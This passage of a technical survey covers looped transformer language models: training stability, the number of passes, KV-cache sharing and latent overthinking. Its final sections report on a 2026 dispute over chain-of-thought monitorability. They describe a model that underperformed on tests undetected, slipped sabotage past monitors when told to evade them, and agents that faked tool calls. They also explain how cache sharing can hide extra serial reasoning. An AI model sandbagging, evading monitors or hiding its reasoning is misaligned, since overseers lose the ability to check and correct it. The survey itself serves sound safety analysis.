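Here p(t) is the probability of stopping at pass t, ℓ(t) is the prediction error at that pass, and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all four are equal. Later passes usually predict a little better, so the gate gives them more weight. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further. Without the entropy term, this feedback tends to continue until the gate always picks the last pass. Subtracting the entropy rewards the gate for spreading probability across the passes, and β sets the size of the reward. The term favours no particular depth, unlike the halting penalty in Graves's earlier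 method, which pushed networks to stop early.

A second stage freezes the language model and trains the gate to continue when another pass would noticeably reduce the error. On MMLU, the gate reached about 66% with an average of 2.5 passes, compared with 67% with all four. A simpler rule, stopping when the hidden state has nearly stopped changing, came within a point or two.

Variable stopping made it harder to improve Ouro further with reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate many answers quickly. The fast software for this is designed for models in which every token takes the same path. The team was able to train Ouro normally with a fixed four passes, but this brought no improvement, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain.

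In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a router to set the number of passes for each token. In one version, the router assigns the number at the start; in the other, it chooses before each pass which tokens will continue. Later passes leave stopped tokens out of the attention computation and need not store keys and values for them. With this method, models based on designs of 135 million to 1.7 billion weights made better predictions than ordinary transformers given the same training computation.

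### Storing facts and combining them

The Ouro team also tested whether looping helps a model store knowledge or use it. To measure storage, they trained small models on invented biographies, each giving a person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer. Because the details were random, the team could calculate how many bits each model had memorised. The models stored about two bits per weight with or without looping.

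One experiment tested how well models use knowledge by having them evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, such as (a × b) + c, and give the remainder after dividing the result by 23. The model needs to know only a small set of arithmetic rules, but it has to apply them in the right order and answer without writing any working. On expressions with up to 24 operations, an ordinary 3-layer model got 11.0% right, an ordinary 12-layer model got 34.8%, and a 3-layer model looped four times got 92.2%.

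The 12-layer model does as much computation as the looped one and has four times as many layers to store information. It could have matched the looped model exactly by learning the same three layers four times over, but it didn't do so in training. The researchers suggest that sharing weights gives training far fewer possibilities to search. This got some support from a test on chains of facts, with questions of the form "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" and three links to follow. Models with more loops learned to answer them from fewer examples.

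These experiments give a clearer account of the pattern in Huginn's scores and in those of Saunshi and colleagues. Extra passes hardly change Inkling 2 Mini's factual scores, which also fits this account. However, the experiments used tiny models and artificial tasks, and questions in ordinary benchmarks usually require both kinds of ability.

### Turning a finished model into a looped one

Huginn and Ouro needed expensive training from scratch. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) instead started from ordinary pretrained models. This is possible because every layer of a transformer adds its results to the same hidden state, so a later layer's output is in roughly, though not exactly, the format that an earlier layer can read. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) cites McLeish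 and Li's work as its closest precedent and treats preserving what the original model does and making the looped block's output suitable as its own next input as the central problems.

McLeish and colleagues converted TinyLlama, an open model with 22 layers and 1.1 billion weights, into a looped model. They kept the first four layers as the prelude, layers 11 to 18 as the core and the last four as the coda. They discarded layers 5 to 10, which left about 73% of the weights, not counting the embedding. As in Huginn, a new matrix merges the prelude's output with the state before each pass through the core.

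They then continued training with a random number of passes, gradually raising the average to the full number. This reduced the compute needed early in training and, in their tests, did not make the final model worse.

Removing layers damages a model, so it also needs a recovery period, which the researchers call healing. They healed the looped TinyLlama by training it on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then trained it on another 26 billion that mixed web text with mathematics and other instruction data. Without healing, the looped model scored 32.7% on ARC-Challenge, below the unlooped TinyLlama's 35.2%. With healing, it scored 37.7%, and the unlooped model scored 36.5% after training on the same texts.

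On GSM8K, the healed model solved 26.5% of the problems with one pass and 51.2% with 32. The unlooped model solved 45.2%. On MMLU the two scored about the same, at 44.8% and 44.4%. The looped model used more computation, both in training and at run time. In separate experiments on mathematical text, McLeish and colleagues compared looped and unlooped models at equal training computation. The two kinds performed about equally at small budgets, but the looped models continued to improve after the unlooped ones had levelled off.

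Reusing trained layers also required much less training than starting from random weights. The team trained two looped models of identical shape on 120 billion tokens, one built from the layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 and one with random initial weights. The randomly initialized model was still well behind at the end. By extrapolating the training curves, the researchers estimated that it would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. All their models had about a billion weights or fewer, and the researchers had not yet shown that the method works at larger scales.

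The converted TinyLlama averaged four passes in training but still worked well at 32, while Ouro, also trained mostly with four, lost accuracy beyond four. A plausible reason is that TinyLlama's pass count was random during training, so it would sometimes have run well past four. The models also differ in other ways. For example, only TinyLlama receives a fresh copy of the input on each pass.

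## January to October 2026: how many passes help, and what goes wrong

Extra passes had eventually stopped helping in Huginn and Ouro. In 2026 several groups tried to find out why this happens and whether better training could make more passes useful. In some models the hidden state grew out of control, and in others the later passes repeated or even undid earlier work. Every added pass also took time and memory.

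### Keeping the hidden state under control

The earlier toy loops grew when each pass doubled the state and settled when it halved it. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, applied the same reasoning to looped language models. They write one pass as:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e)

Here e is the input from the layers before the loop. The matrix A sets how much of the old state carries over, B sets how much of the input enters, and R stands for everything the transformer layers add. R is too complicated to analyse, so the analysis leaves it out. Whether the state settles then depends on A's eigenvalues, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks the state along particular directions. If the largest is below 1 in size, old states fade, as they did with the factor 0.5. If it is above 1, the state grows with every pass.

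Earlier designs did not guarantee a factor below 1. Simply adding the input to the state makes the factor exactly 1, and Huginn's learned merge allows any value. Although the simplified equation leaves out most of the model, it distinguished failed training runs from successful ones in Prairie and colleagues' experiments. The largest learned factor was 1 or more in the runs that failed and below 1 in those that succeeded.

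Their own design, Parcae, makes A a diagonal matrix and computes each diagonal entry as the exponential of a negative number, so these entries stay between 0 and 1 throughout training. Parcae trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, up to 0.001. An unconstrained model trained successfully only at the lowest rate, 0.0002, and one with extra normalisation, as in Huginn, only at the lowest two. Parcae also normalises the input e and draws a separate number of passes for each text in a batch, which removed most of the remaining spikes in the training error. With 350 million weights, it reached a perplexity of 10.09, compared with 10.76 for a model of Huginn's design.

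In an online summary of the work, Prairie and colleagues say that Parcae achieves the quality of a transformer twice its size. These are the scores behind that claim (Core and Core-Extended are averages over collections of benchmarks):

| Model | Perplexity | Core | Core-Extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 770 million weights | 13.08 | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| Parcae, 770 million weights | 12.49 | 25.1 | 15.2 |
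| Ordinary, 1.3 billion weights | 11.95 | 25.5 | 15.9 |

Looping closed 87% of the gap between the two ordinary models on Core, but only 58% on Core-Extended and 52% in perplexity, so "twice its size" holds for the most favourable of the three measures. All three models trained on the same amount of text, but the looped one did more computation per token.

Prairie and colleagues also compared looped and unlooped models with the same number of weights and the same total training computation, so the looped models saw less text. At the smaller of two model sizes, the unlooped model scored slightly higher at the lowest compute budget, and the looped one led at the three larger budgets, by 16.2 to 15.0 at the largest. At the bigger size, the looped model scored lower at the lowest budget, tied at the next and led by 20.1 to 18.1 at the largest. Extra passes therefore seem to be a better use of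 computation than extra text once a model has seen a lot of text for its size. A developer with enough memory could also use the computation for a larger model, which this comparison doesn't cover.

### Why several groups settled on two passes

Even in a stable loop, the gains from extra passes shrink quickly. A Parcae model with 140 million weights scored 7.5 on Core with one pass, 13.5 with four and 14.0 with eight. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* estimated that r passes through a block are worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. By that formula, two passes are worth 1.4 blocks, three 1.7 and four 1.9, while the computation doubles, triples and quadruples.

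A much sharper limit appeared in Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, who trained four code models of 7 billion weights from scratch on 18 trillion tokens, half of them code. The models differed only in whether they made one, two, three or four passes through their 14 layers, and each used the same number in training and testing. The table gives their scores on fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified), on contest problems (LiveCodeBench) and on writing short functions (HumanEval+), with the average over ten benchmarks:

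| Passes | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 81.1 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 84.1 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 75.0 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 76.8 | 34.3 |

The second pass helped a lot, but adding a third made the results worse than with one pass. However, LoopCoder-v2 uses an unusual kind of loop. In an ordinary, sequential loop, a token's second pass has to wait for its first. LoopCoder-v2's parallel loop avoids the wait by shifting the states along by one token. For example, the second pass for token 10 starts from token 10's embedding plus the first-pass output of token 9. The model has already processed token 9, so it can start all of token 10's passes at once. This takes the same amount of arithmetic as a sequential loop, but generates text nearly as fast as a single pass. To save memory, later passes read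 the first pass's keys and values, plus their own for only the most recent 64 tokens.

The shift creates a mismatch, because token 10's second pass builds on a state that the model computed for an earlier token. Yang and colleagues measure this mismatch by the average distance between neighbouring tokens' states, and find that it is about the same at every pass. Later passes help less, though. The second pass changed attention and predictions the most. After it, the tokens' states became less varied, attention heads increasingly duplicated one another, and successive updates to the state partly reversed each other. Because the mismatch stays about the same while the benefit falls, another pass eventually does more harm than good.

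This explanation fits the scores, but the evidence for it is indirect. The harm and the benefit are measured in different units, so their sizes can't be compared. In the four-pass model, the third pass still shifted the predictions about three quarters as much as the second did. All the looped models used the shifted design, so the study doesn't show how a sequential loop would have performed on the same data. Yang and colleagues say that standard looping avoids the harm caused by the offset. The steep drop at three passes is therefore weak evidence against sequential loops such as the one in Inkling 2 Mini, which also makes three passes.

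The study's two-pass model scored 35.4 on LiveCodeBench, and 62.3 after further training to write out its reasoning. As with Huginn, looping and written reasoning worked best together.

Sequential loops also provide some evidence for two passes. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), by a lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes an open-weight model with 3 billion weights outside its embedding. The lab trained it on 28 trillion tokens and designed it for agent tasks such as using software tools. The model runs its whole stack twice. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the stack has 22 layers, so the effective depth is 44. The bottom layer has to handle raw embeddings on the first pass and the top layer's output on the second, unlike in Huginn and Inkling 2 Mini, which repeat only their middle layers.

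The lab found that using more than two passes improved the model only marginally and made training much slower and less stable. It also found that training a looped model from scratch worked significantly better than converting a finished one. The base model solved 92.7% of GSM8K, compared with 85.9% for its predecessor, Nanbeige4-3B. The lab had also enlarged and improved the training text, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from looping.

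### Experts that repeat themselves

In a Mixture-of-Experts model, designers can offset the extra passes by reducing the computation in each layer run, which keeps the computation per token constant, and then adding experts to restore the total number of weights. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, did both. In one of its comparisons, the ordinary model has 12 layers with 192 experts each, and the looped model runs the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer runs. The researchers narrowed the looped model's hidden state from 1,280 numbers to 1,056 and raised the number of experts to 288 per layer. They also adjusted attention to keep the KV cache about the same size.

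The looped models predicted text better at every size tested, up to 54 billion weights, even with computation, weights and cache nearly equal. They reached the same error with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation. The improvement was largest on code. This is stronger evidence for looping than most earlier studies provide, because extra computation can't explain the improvement. The models also looped half of their layers, the same share as Inkling 2 Mini. But in these tests, too, two passes did better than three or four.

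He and colleagues argue that looped MoE models get stuck at two passes because of two faults. One is that the hidden state grows from pass to pass. A layer that runs repeatedly tends to add similar outputs, which accumulate instead of cancelling out. In their smallest model, with about 100 million weights, plain looping raised perplexity from 26.3 with one pass to 27.6 with three. With six passes, training broke down and perplexity exceeded 1,300.

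The other fault, which they call expert-selection collapse, is in the routers. A router applies the same weights to the hidden state on every pass and tends to select nearly the same experts each time. The extra passes take as much compute as before but use few new weights.

Their recipe, LOOM, has three main remedies:

- It multiplies each layer's output by 0.5/(H√M) before adding it to the state, where H is the number of passes and M the number of layers in the loop. For nine passes through ten layers, the factor is about 0.018.
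- It mixes the token's embedding back into the state at the start of each pass after the first. With ten layers, the embedding makes up about 8% of the mixture on the second pass and 2% on the ninth.
- It gives each layer a separate router for every pass. All of a layer's routers choose from the same experts, so this adds few weights.

LOOM also carries a running average of earlier attention outputs from pass to pass. He and colleagues tested the parts by removing them one at a time from a nine-pass model of 350 million weights, partway through training. The full recipe had a perplexity of 18.6. It rose to 24.6 without the scaling and to 26.1 without the embedding, but only to 19.8 when all passes shared a router. The growing state was evidently a more serious fault than the shared router. *SMELT* supports this, since looping helped even though its two passes chose largely overlapping experts.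 The second pass mostly strengthened the first pass's updates, and it also moved attention from the opening tokens, where transformers often leave it by default, to more relevant ones.

For their comparison at nearly equal computation, He and colleagues kept the model at ten layers and 700 million weights and offset each added pass by using fewer experts per token:

| Passes | Experts per token | Relative computation | Perplexity |
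|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1.00 | 18.36 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.00 | 17.37 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.07 | 16.91 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 16.58 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.07 | 16.54 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.07 | 16.57 |

Five passes performed best, but they were only slightly better than four and used 7% more computation. More than half of the improvement came with the second pass. Average accuracy on seven reasoning tests rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%. Unlike *SMELT*, this comparison also let the KV cache grow with the number of passes. Still, the table shows that a third and fourth pass can improve a small MoE model enough to justify the extra computation if the training recipe suits them.

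In runs that did not hold computation constant, the best number of passes was higher. A model with 1.7 billion weights improved from a perplexity of 9.62 with one pass to 7.77 with nine, then got slightly worse with twelve. These longer loops relied on a training method that splits the passes into segments of up to three and trains each segment separately. In one test of this method, on a three-pass model, a single segment covered the whole loop. The method should therefore have made no difference, yet the reported perplexity was 18.3 with it and 26.6 without. Something else probably differed between those runs. The equal-computation runs didn't use this method, so their results don't depend on it.

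### One KV cache for every pass

If each pass stores its own keys and values, memory also limits the number of passes. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that looping doubled the peak memory for attention, and that the long reasoning needed for agent tasks would not fit on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. Nanbeige's developers had tried sharing one cache between the two passes. This halved the cache size but gave consistently smaller improvements, so they kept a separate cache for each pass.

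Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, offer an explanation of when sharing works. If the states of earlier tokens have almost stopped changing by the last pass, so have their keys and values, and the model can keep just the final set. A new token reads that set on every pass. The set is nearly what a full cache would provide on the token's late passes. It differs on the early passes, but the difference matters little if each pass shrinks the effect of earlier ones, as F(h) = 0.5h + x does. Huang and colleagues prove that under these conditions the shared and full caches lead to the same fixed point.

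The team tested cache sharing on models of up to 1.6 billion weights. Each model had four layers and ran the middle two five times, so a full cache held 12 sets of keys and values per token and a shared one held four. A model that had always made five passes in training solved 50.6% of GSM8K with the full cache but only 21.2% with the shared one. Such a model's state doesn't have to settle over the passes, because only the state after the fifth pass matters. Training with a random number of passes, as in Huginn, gave 47.6% with the shared cache. The team's own method, which adjusts the mix of pass counts during training and uses an entropy term to keep the mix broad, gave 47.9% with the shared cache.

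For comparison, an ordinary model with four separate layers, which needs the same memory as the looped models, solved 7.2% of GSM8K. An ordinary model with 12 separate layers solved 48.8%, using about as much training computation as the looped models but three times the cache. The looped model averaged 60.0 on seven other tests, much closer to the 12-layer model's 61.5 than to the four-layer model's 51.1.

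Huang and colleagues used the same idea to make reading long prompts up to 1.79 times as fast, by training a small network to predict a prompt's final states directly. This lowered the average score by 1.0 point in the smallest model and 4.5 points in the largest, so the method may not suit bigger models.

Huang and colleagues say that sharing ruins Ouro's accuracy on GSM8K with four passes, but Ouro's developers had earlier seen almost no loss. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that Ouro's developers did not share the prompt's sets. Huang and colleagues do, which probably explains the difference.

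Training with random pass counts does not guarantee that sharing the KV cache will work. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) found that sharing failed in the 1.3-billion-weight Parcae model, which had been trained this way. The model's states still settled, but the shared cache led them to a different fixed point and made the output worse.

A model can also share the first pass's keys and values across passes if it is trained that way from the start. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) measured a perplexity increase of only 1% to 3% in small models trained this way. Without such training, sharing is safer on later passes. *LoopKV* (2026) compared two ways of saving memory in a 24-layer looped model: reusing the final pass's keys and values, or storing each pass's own at two bits per number. Reuse did less damage than two-bit storage in 21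 of the 24 layers on the third pass, in six on the second and in none on the first.

### When later passes undo correct work

Sharing a cache works best if the state settles, but a state can reach the right answer and then move away from it. Li, Muhtar and colleagues call this latent overthinking in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026). They studied it in TRM, a looped network with 7 million weights that solves puzzles. They ran TRM on very hard sudokus for 72 rounds of 26 layer runs each and decoded its answer after every round.

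TRM solved 62.2% of the puzzles after 18 rounds and 58.1% after 72. It kept changing cells throughout, and between rounds 36 and 72 it turned 20.9% of its correct entries into wrong ones at least once. After TRM solved a puzzle, its state barely changed for about five rounds, then began to drift again. It lost 19.7% of its solutions within 36 rounds of reaching them.

Li and colleagues blame the rule that each pass hands only its newest output to the next. If a bad pass damages the state, the next one has no earlier version to return to. Their alternative, InfiLoop, passes on a running average:

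h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) × (z(t) − h(t−1))

Here z(t) is the new output and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the share of the change that the model accepts. A learned scorer rates each output, and γ(t) rises when the new output scores well against the average so far. The average needs only one extra list of numbers and one extra number per token, however many passes the model makes.

γ averaged about 0.40 during the search for a solution, jumped to 0.91 on the round that completed the puzzle, and then fell to 0.56, the value it would have if all outputs scored equally. The scorer received no information about which boards were correct. InfiLoop solved 90.9% of the puzzles after 72 rounds, and every puzzle it had solved was still solved 36 rounds later.

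The decline may not be typical of TRM. Elsewhere in the paper, a retrained version reached 83.65% after 24,960 layer runs, far more than the 1,872 at which the first test ended. TRM networks are also tiny and revise a whole board at once, and a language model that makes three passes per token uses far fewer layer runs. Still, some looped language models show a similar decline, as Ouro did on AIME problems. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) attributes overthinking to models doing most of the useful computation in the early passes and drifting in the late ones. Its remedy gives the model its current depth in the loop and limits the size of each update, without retraining the original weights.

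Giving the model its position in the computation can also help it stop early. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) gives each pass two numbers: its position, from 0 to 1, and the size of the step to take. A user who wants four passes instead of eight can ask for steps twice as large. In training, the model does a full run and a shorter one on each batch, and a penalty pulls the final state of the short run towards that of the full one. With three layers and eight passes, LoopFormer reached a perplexity of 10.3, compared with 10.9 for a plain loop of the same shape and 9.5 for an ordinary model with 24 separate layers.

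## September 2026: the dispute over reasoning that is not written down

On 1 September 2026, Amir Efrati reported in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) that OpenAI's next flagship model, Astra, used recurrent depth. Until then, looping had mostly interested people who build models. Efrati's source, who knew about Astra's development, said the technique improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. According to the excerpts in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Efrati did not describe this as necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were concerned that other developers might take the technique much further.

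Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*). Within hours Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so his statement sets only a rough ceiling and doesn't reveal the number of passes. It doesn't mention looping either, though Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), another LessWrong post, guesses that Astra makes three or four passes.

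OpenAI did confirm that Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. In one test of that control with chains of thought about a thousand tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Pachocki told reporters OpenAI would have to extend chain-of-thought monitoring, add other methods such as monitoring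 the model's activations, or get its models to write more.

Researchers dispute how much the loop contributed to this decline. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes it to a jump in intelligence and not to changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for a jump in intelligence to explain. It also notes that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, whereas earlier OpenAI research had found that such training reduces a model's control. This suggests that something else changed, but it could have been the training and not the loop. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes. That is far above the trend for earlier OpenAI models, but the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the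 problems in training. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an otherwise identical model that has no loop.

### Why models have had to think in writing

The worry about looping goes back to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and about forty researchers in all. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the Astra dispute had written it. Pachocki co-wrote it, as did Ryan Greenblatt, who became one of the most prominent critics of Astra's design. John Schulman of Thinking Machines endorsed the paper.

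Its central argument is that a task with enough dependent steps forces an ordinary transformer to write some of them down, because information can return to the bottom of the model only through a written token. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself to another machine, would require this kind of multi-step planning. They also expect the written steps to be readable, because models learn to write by imitating human text.

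Models often think out loud when they don't need to, but Korbak and colleagues put less trust in that habit because training could remove it. They acknowledge that the argument from necessity has gaps too. A model might write only the innocent part of its reasoning, and some harmful acts take little reasoning. More reinforcement learning, or training that rewards certain kinds of chain of thought, could also make the text less informative without any change in architecture.

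Looping weakens the argument from necessity because a model that can do more computation before each token can solve harder tasks without writing down its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues listed architectures that reason in hidden states among the threats to monitoring, and cited the Huginn paper as an example.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, turned the argument into a measurement. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation between one readable step and the next. The researchers count elementary operations rather than layers, because designers disagree about what makes up a layer. Only operations that must happen one after another add to the depth. Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of two, because a machine can add both pairs at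 the same time and then add the two results.

By this count, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1 billion weights, has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest, with 27 billion, has a depth of at most 11,662. The largest model has 27 times as many weights, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. A model that fed its last hidden state back in as its next input, in place of a written token, would multiply its depth by the number of times it did so. This design could increase hidden computation far faster than ordinary scaling does.

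### The reply that only effective depth matters

Raschka considered the alarm overblown, arguing that a looped transformer's reuse of layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. Extra passes through the layers add computation before the next token, just as extra layers do. A model that makes more passes may write fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a larger model, such as Sol compared with OpenAI's smaller Luna.

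Looped models can still write out a chain of thought, though looping may reduce how much of their reasoning appears in it. Huginn and Ouro both write out their reasoning when asked to, and do much better on mathematics when they do. Some of the coverage misunderstood this, including Kahn, who wrote that a looped model's only output in natural language is the final answer.

Other defenders of the design point to effective depth. A model that runs 32 layers twice does as many layer runs as one that runs 64 layers once, so they see no obvious reason why it should be harder to monitor. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts this argument and suggests that the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights restricts what it can compute.

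Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026), from the AI safety group where Greenblatt then worked, treats the two cases alike. It defines a readable step more specifically than Google DeepMind did, and counts ordinary written reasoning as readable even if later training makes it hard to follow. It also gives a rough formula for an ordinary transformer's depth:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

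Here D is the length of the hidden state and T is the number of tokens in the context, with both logarithms rounded up. If D is 4,096 and T is 131,072, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 to the depth. A 24-layer model then has a depth of 1,968, and running its middle 12 layers three times doubles this to 3,936. Redwood allows more powerful elementary operations than Google DeepMind does, so the two groups' figures are not comparable. The highest depth Redwood found for an open-weight model that reasons in text was about 17,000.

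A looped model's depth can therefore be well within the range of existing models. Redwood still considers a doubling significant, because depth in ordinary models has grown so slowly that this equals years of progress. The measure indicates how much hidden serial computation an architecture permits, but not how well a model uses it or how informative its chain of thought is after training.

### The number of passes as a dial

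Greenblatt accepted that Pachocki's figure was useful but said it did not show whether Astra has a "dial" that OpenAI could turn up. The company might have trained the model to use many passes and then released it with a low setting, or a little extra training might be enough to make more passes useful. An ordinary model has no such dial, because adding layers means training a deeper and more expensive model. A looped model may therefore be as easy to monitor today as an ordinary model of the same effective depth, but it could soon be made much deeper.

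Earlier results show that the number of passes can be made adjustable, but that adding passes doesn't always help. Huginn kept improving on some tasks up to about 32 passes, while Ouro lost accuracy beyond four, and several teams settled on two in 2026. McLeish and colleagues' conversions of finished models suggest that a fixed number of passes can be changed later. Thinking Machines Lab deliberately made the number adjustable in the variable-loop model.

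The objection also applies to the whole industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for a common standard. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies for regular, externally verified reports on how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

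Researchers do not agree on how much depth is dangerous. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, had earlier suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 serial operations pass between readable steps. By Roger's coarser count, GPT-3 uses about 400 operations per token, so it could loop 250 times and stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute has argued that such limits are far too generous. The specialists in circuit complexity whom Irving consulted said a bound on depth has to be very low to rule out much.

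*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* considers the danger that a model could secretly work out how to falsify the record of its own tool use. Its guess is that twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough for this, but that 10 or 20 times might be. In July, OpenAI agents had faked tool calls during an attack on Hugging Face, and investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to establish what had happened.

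### A shared cache can remove the limit

Counting passes per token also assumes that hidden information cannot get from a late pass back to an early one. Baert (2026) points out in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* that some ways of saving cache memory break this assumption.

Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but has room for only five sets of keys and values. The sixth pass then overwrites the first pass's set. When the model makes its first pass on the next token, it reads what it computed on the previous token's sixth pass. Information has moved back five passes without being written as a word, and this can happen again at every token. Over a hundred tokens, the longest hidden chain of computation grows by about 500 passes, and the words written in that time could be meaningless filler. Geiping and colleagues noted this extra depth when they described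 Huginn's cache.

The same is true of any model in which early passes read the last pass's keys and values. It is not true if each pass keeps its own set or all passes share the first pass's set, because then no information flows from a later pass to an earlier one. The number of passes is therefore a poor guide to the total hidden depth unless the developer also explains how the cache works.

Baert then tested how much serial arithmetic OpenAI's models could do without writing. The prompts listed long sequences of operations on a few variables and asked only for a final value. Measured by the sequence length that each model solved half the time, Astra managed about four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. Astra could guess some of the answers using statistical shortcuts, so Baert switched to operations that block the most obvious shortcuts. Astra still led by a factor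 of about three. The results show that a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can do far more than twice as much unwritten serial work, but they don't show that Astra shares its cache, since better training could produce the same lead.

### Decoding the state after each pass

Looping may also make a model easier to observe. The middle layers of an ordinary transformer don't have to produce states that its output layers can decode. Huginn was trained with random numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the state after any pass into next-token probabilities. Running those layers after every pass shows exactly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

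Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this for 260 multiple-choice questions on facts, definitions, logic and arithmetic, including some they designed to mislead. Each question had four options and came in three versions: one with plausible wrong options, one with obviously unrelated wrong options, and one with no correct option. They ran every version with the options in 25 orders and tracked each option's probability over 30 passes.

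Huginn usually began with the probability spread across the options, then shifted it towards one. When asked how biologists classify starfish, it first gave the highest probability to "fish" and later switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Its predictions took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated. When no option was correct, the probability stayed spread out through all 30 passes.

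The model switched answers in 32% of runs with plausible options. Cui and Ye counted a switch only if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, then another led for at least three and remained the final choice. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. They compare this with a 25% chance rate, but every abandoned answer was one of the three wrong options, so a fairer baseline is one third, which is still well below 72%.

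Only 52% of the reversals, which Cui and Ye describe as error correction, ended on the correct answer. Accuracy was 34% higher in runs with a reversal than in runs without one, which implies that runs without a reversal were right only about 39% of the time. Many of these questions were evidently difficult for Huginn.

The study shows that an observer can watch a looped model's preferred answer change, and a monitor could use those changes to flag tokens where the later passes mattered. But it does not show that an observer can recover the reasons for a change. Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results in Huginn's states and found little sign of them. Next-word probabilities also reveal much less about a plan than a paragraph of written reasoning would. The method may fail on a model trained with a fixed number of passes. Cui and Ye tested one small model on short questions, and they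 note that larger models and open-ended writing remain untested.

### How many layers would replace a written chain of thought?

Joey Yudelson tried to estimate how many more layers a model would need to match today's written reasoning without writing any. The estimate used no-CoT time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate without a written chain of thought. A study of 35 open-weight models had found that this horizon doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers or 4.2-fold increase in weights. Yudelson (2026), in *Tentative claim*, judged by eye from a graph that recent models' horizons were seven or eight doublings longer with a chain of thought than without one. Since 1.3⁷ is about 6 and 1.3⁸ about 8, a model with six to eight times as many layers might perform as well without written reasoning as today's models do with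 it. Yudelson suggested that monitoring the chain of thought would then lose almost all its usefulness.

Yudelson presented this as a quick guess, doubted from the start that running layers twice is as good as having twice as many, and later withdrew the framing in an edit. Deeper models usually have many more weights too, so much of the effect that the 1.3-fold figure attributes to layers probably comes from weights. If weights are used instead of layers, eight doublings require 4.2⁸, or nearly 100,000, times as many. Yudelson guessed that doubling the number of passes is worth only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many weights, with rapidly diminishing returns, and ended up less worried about looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, whose author worked on the time-horizon study, also warns that several other factors could have distorted the 1.3-fold figure.

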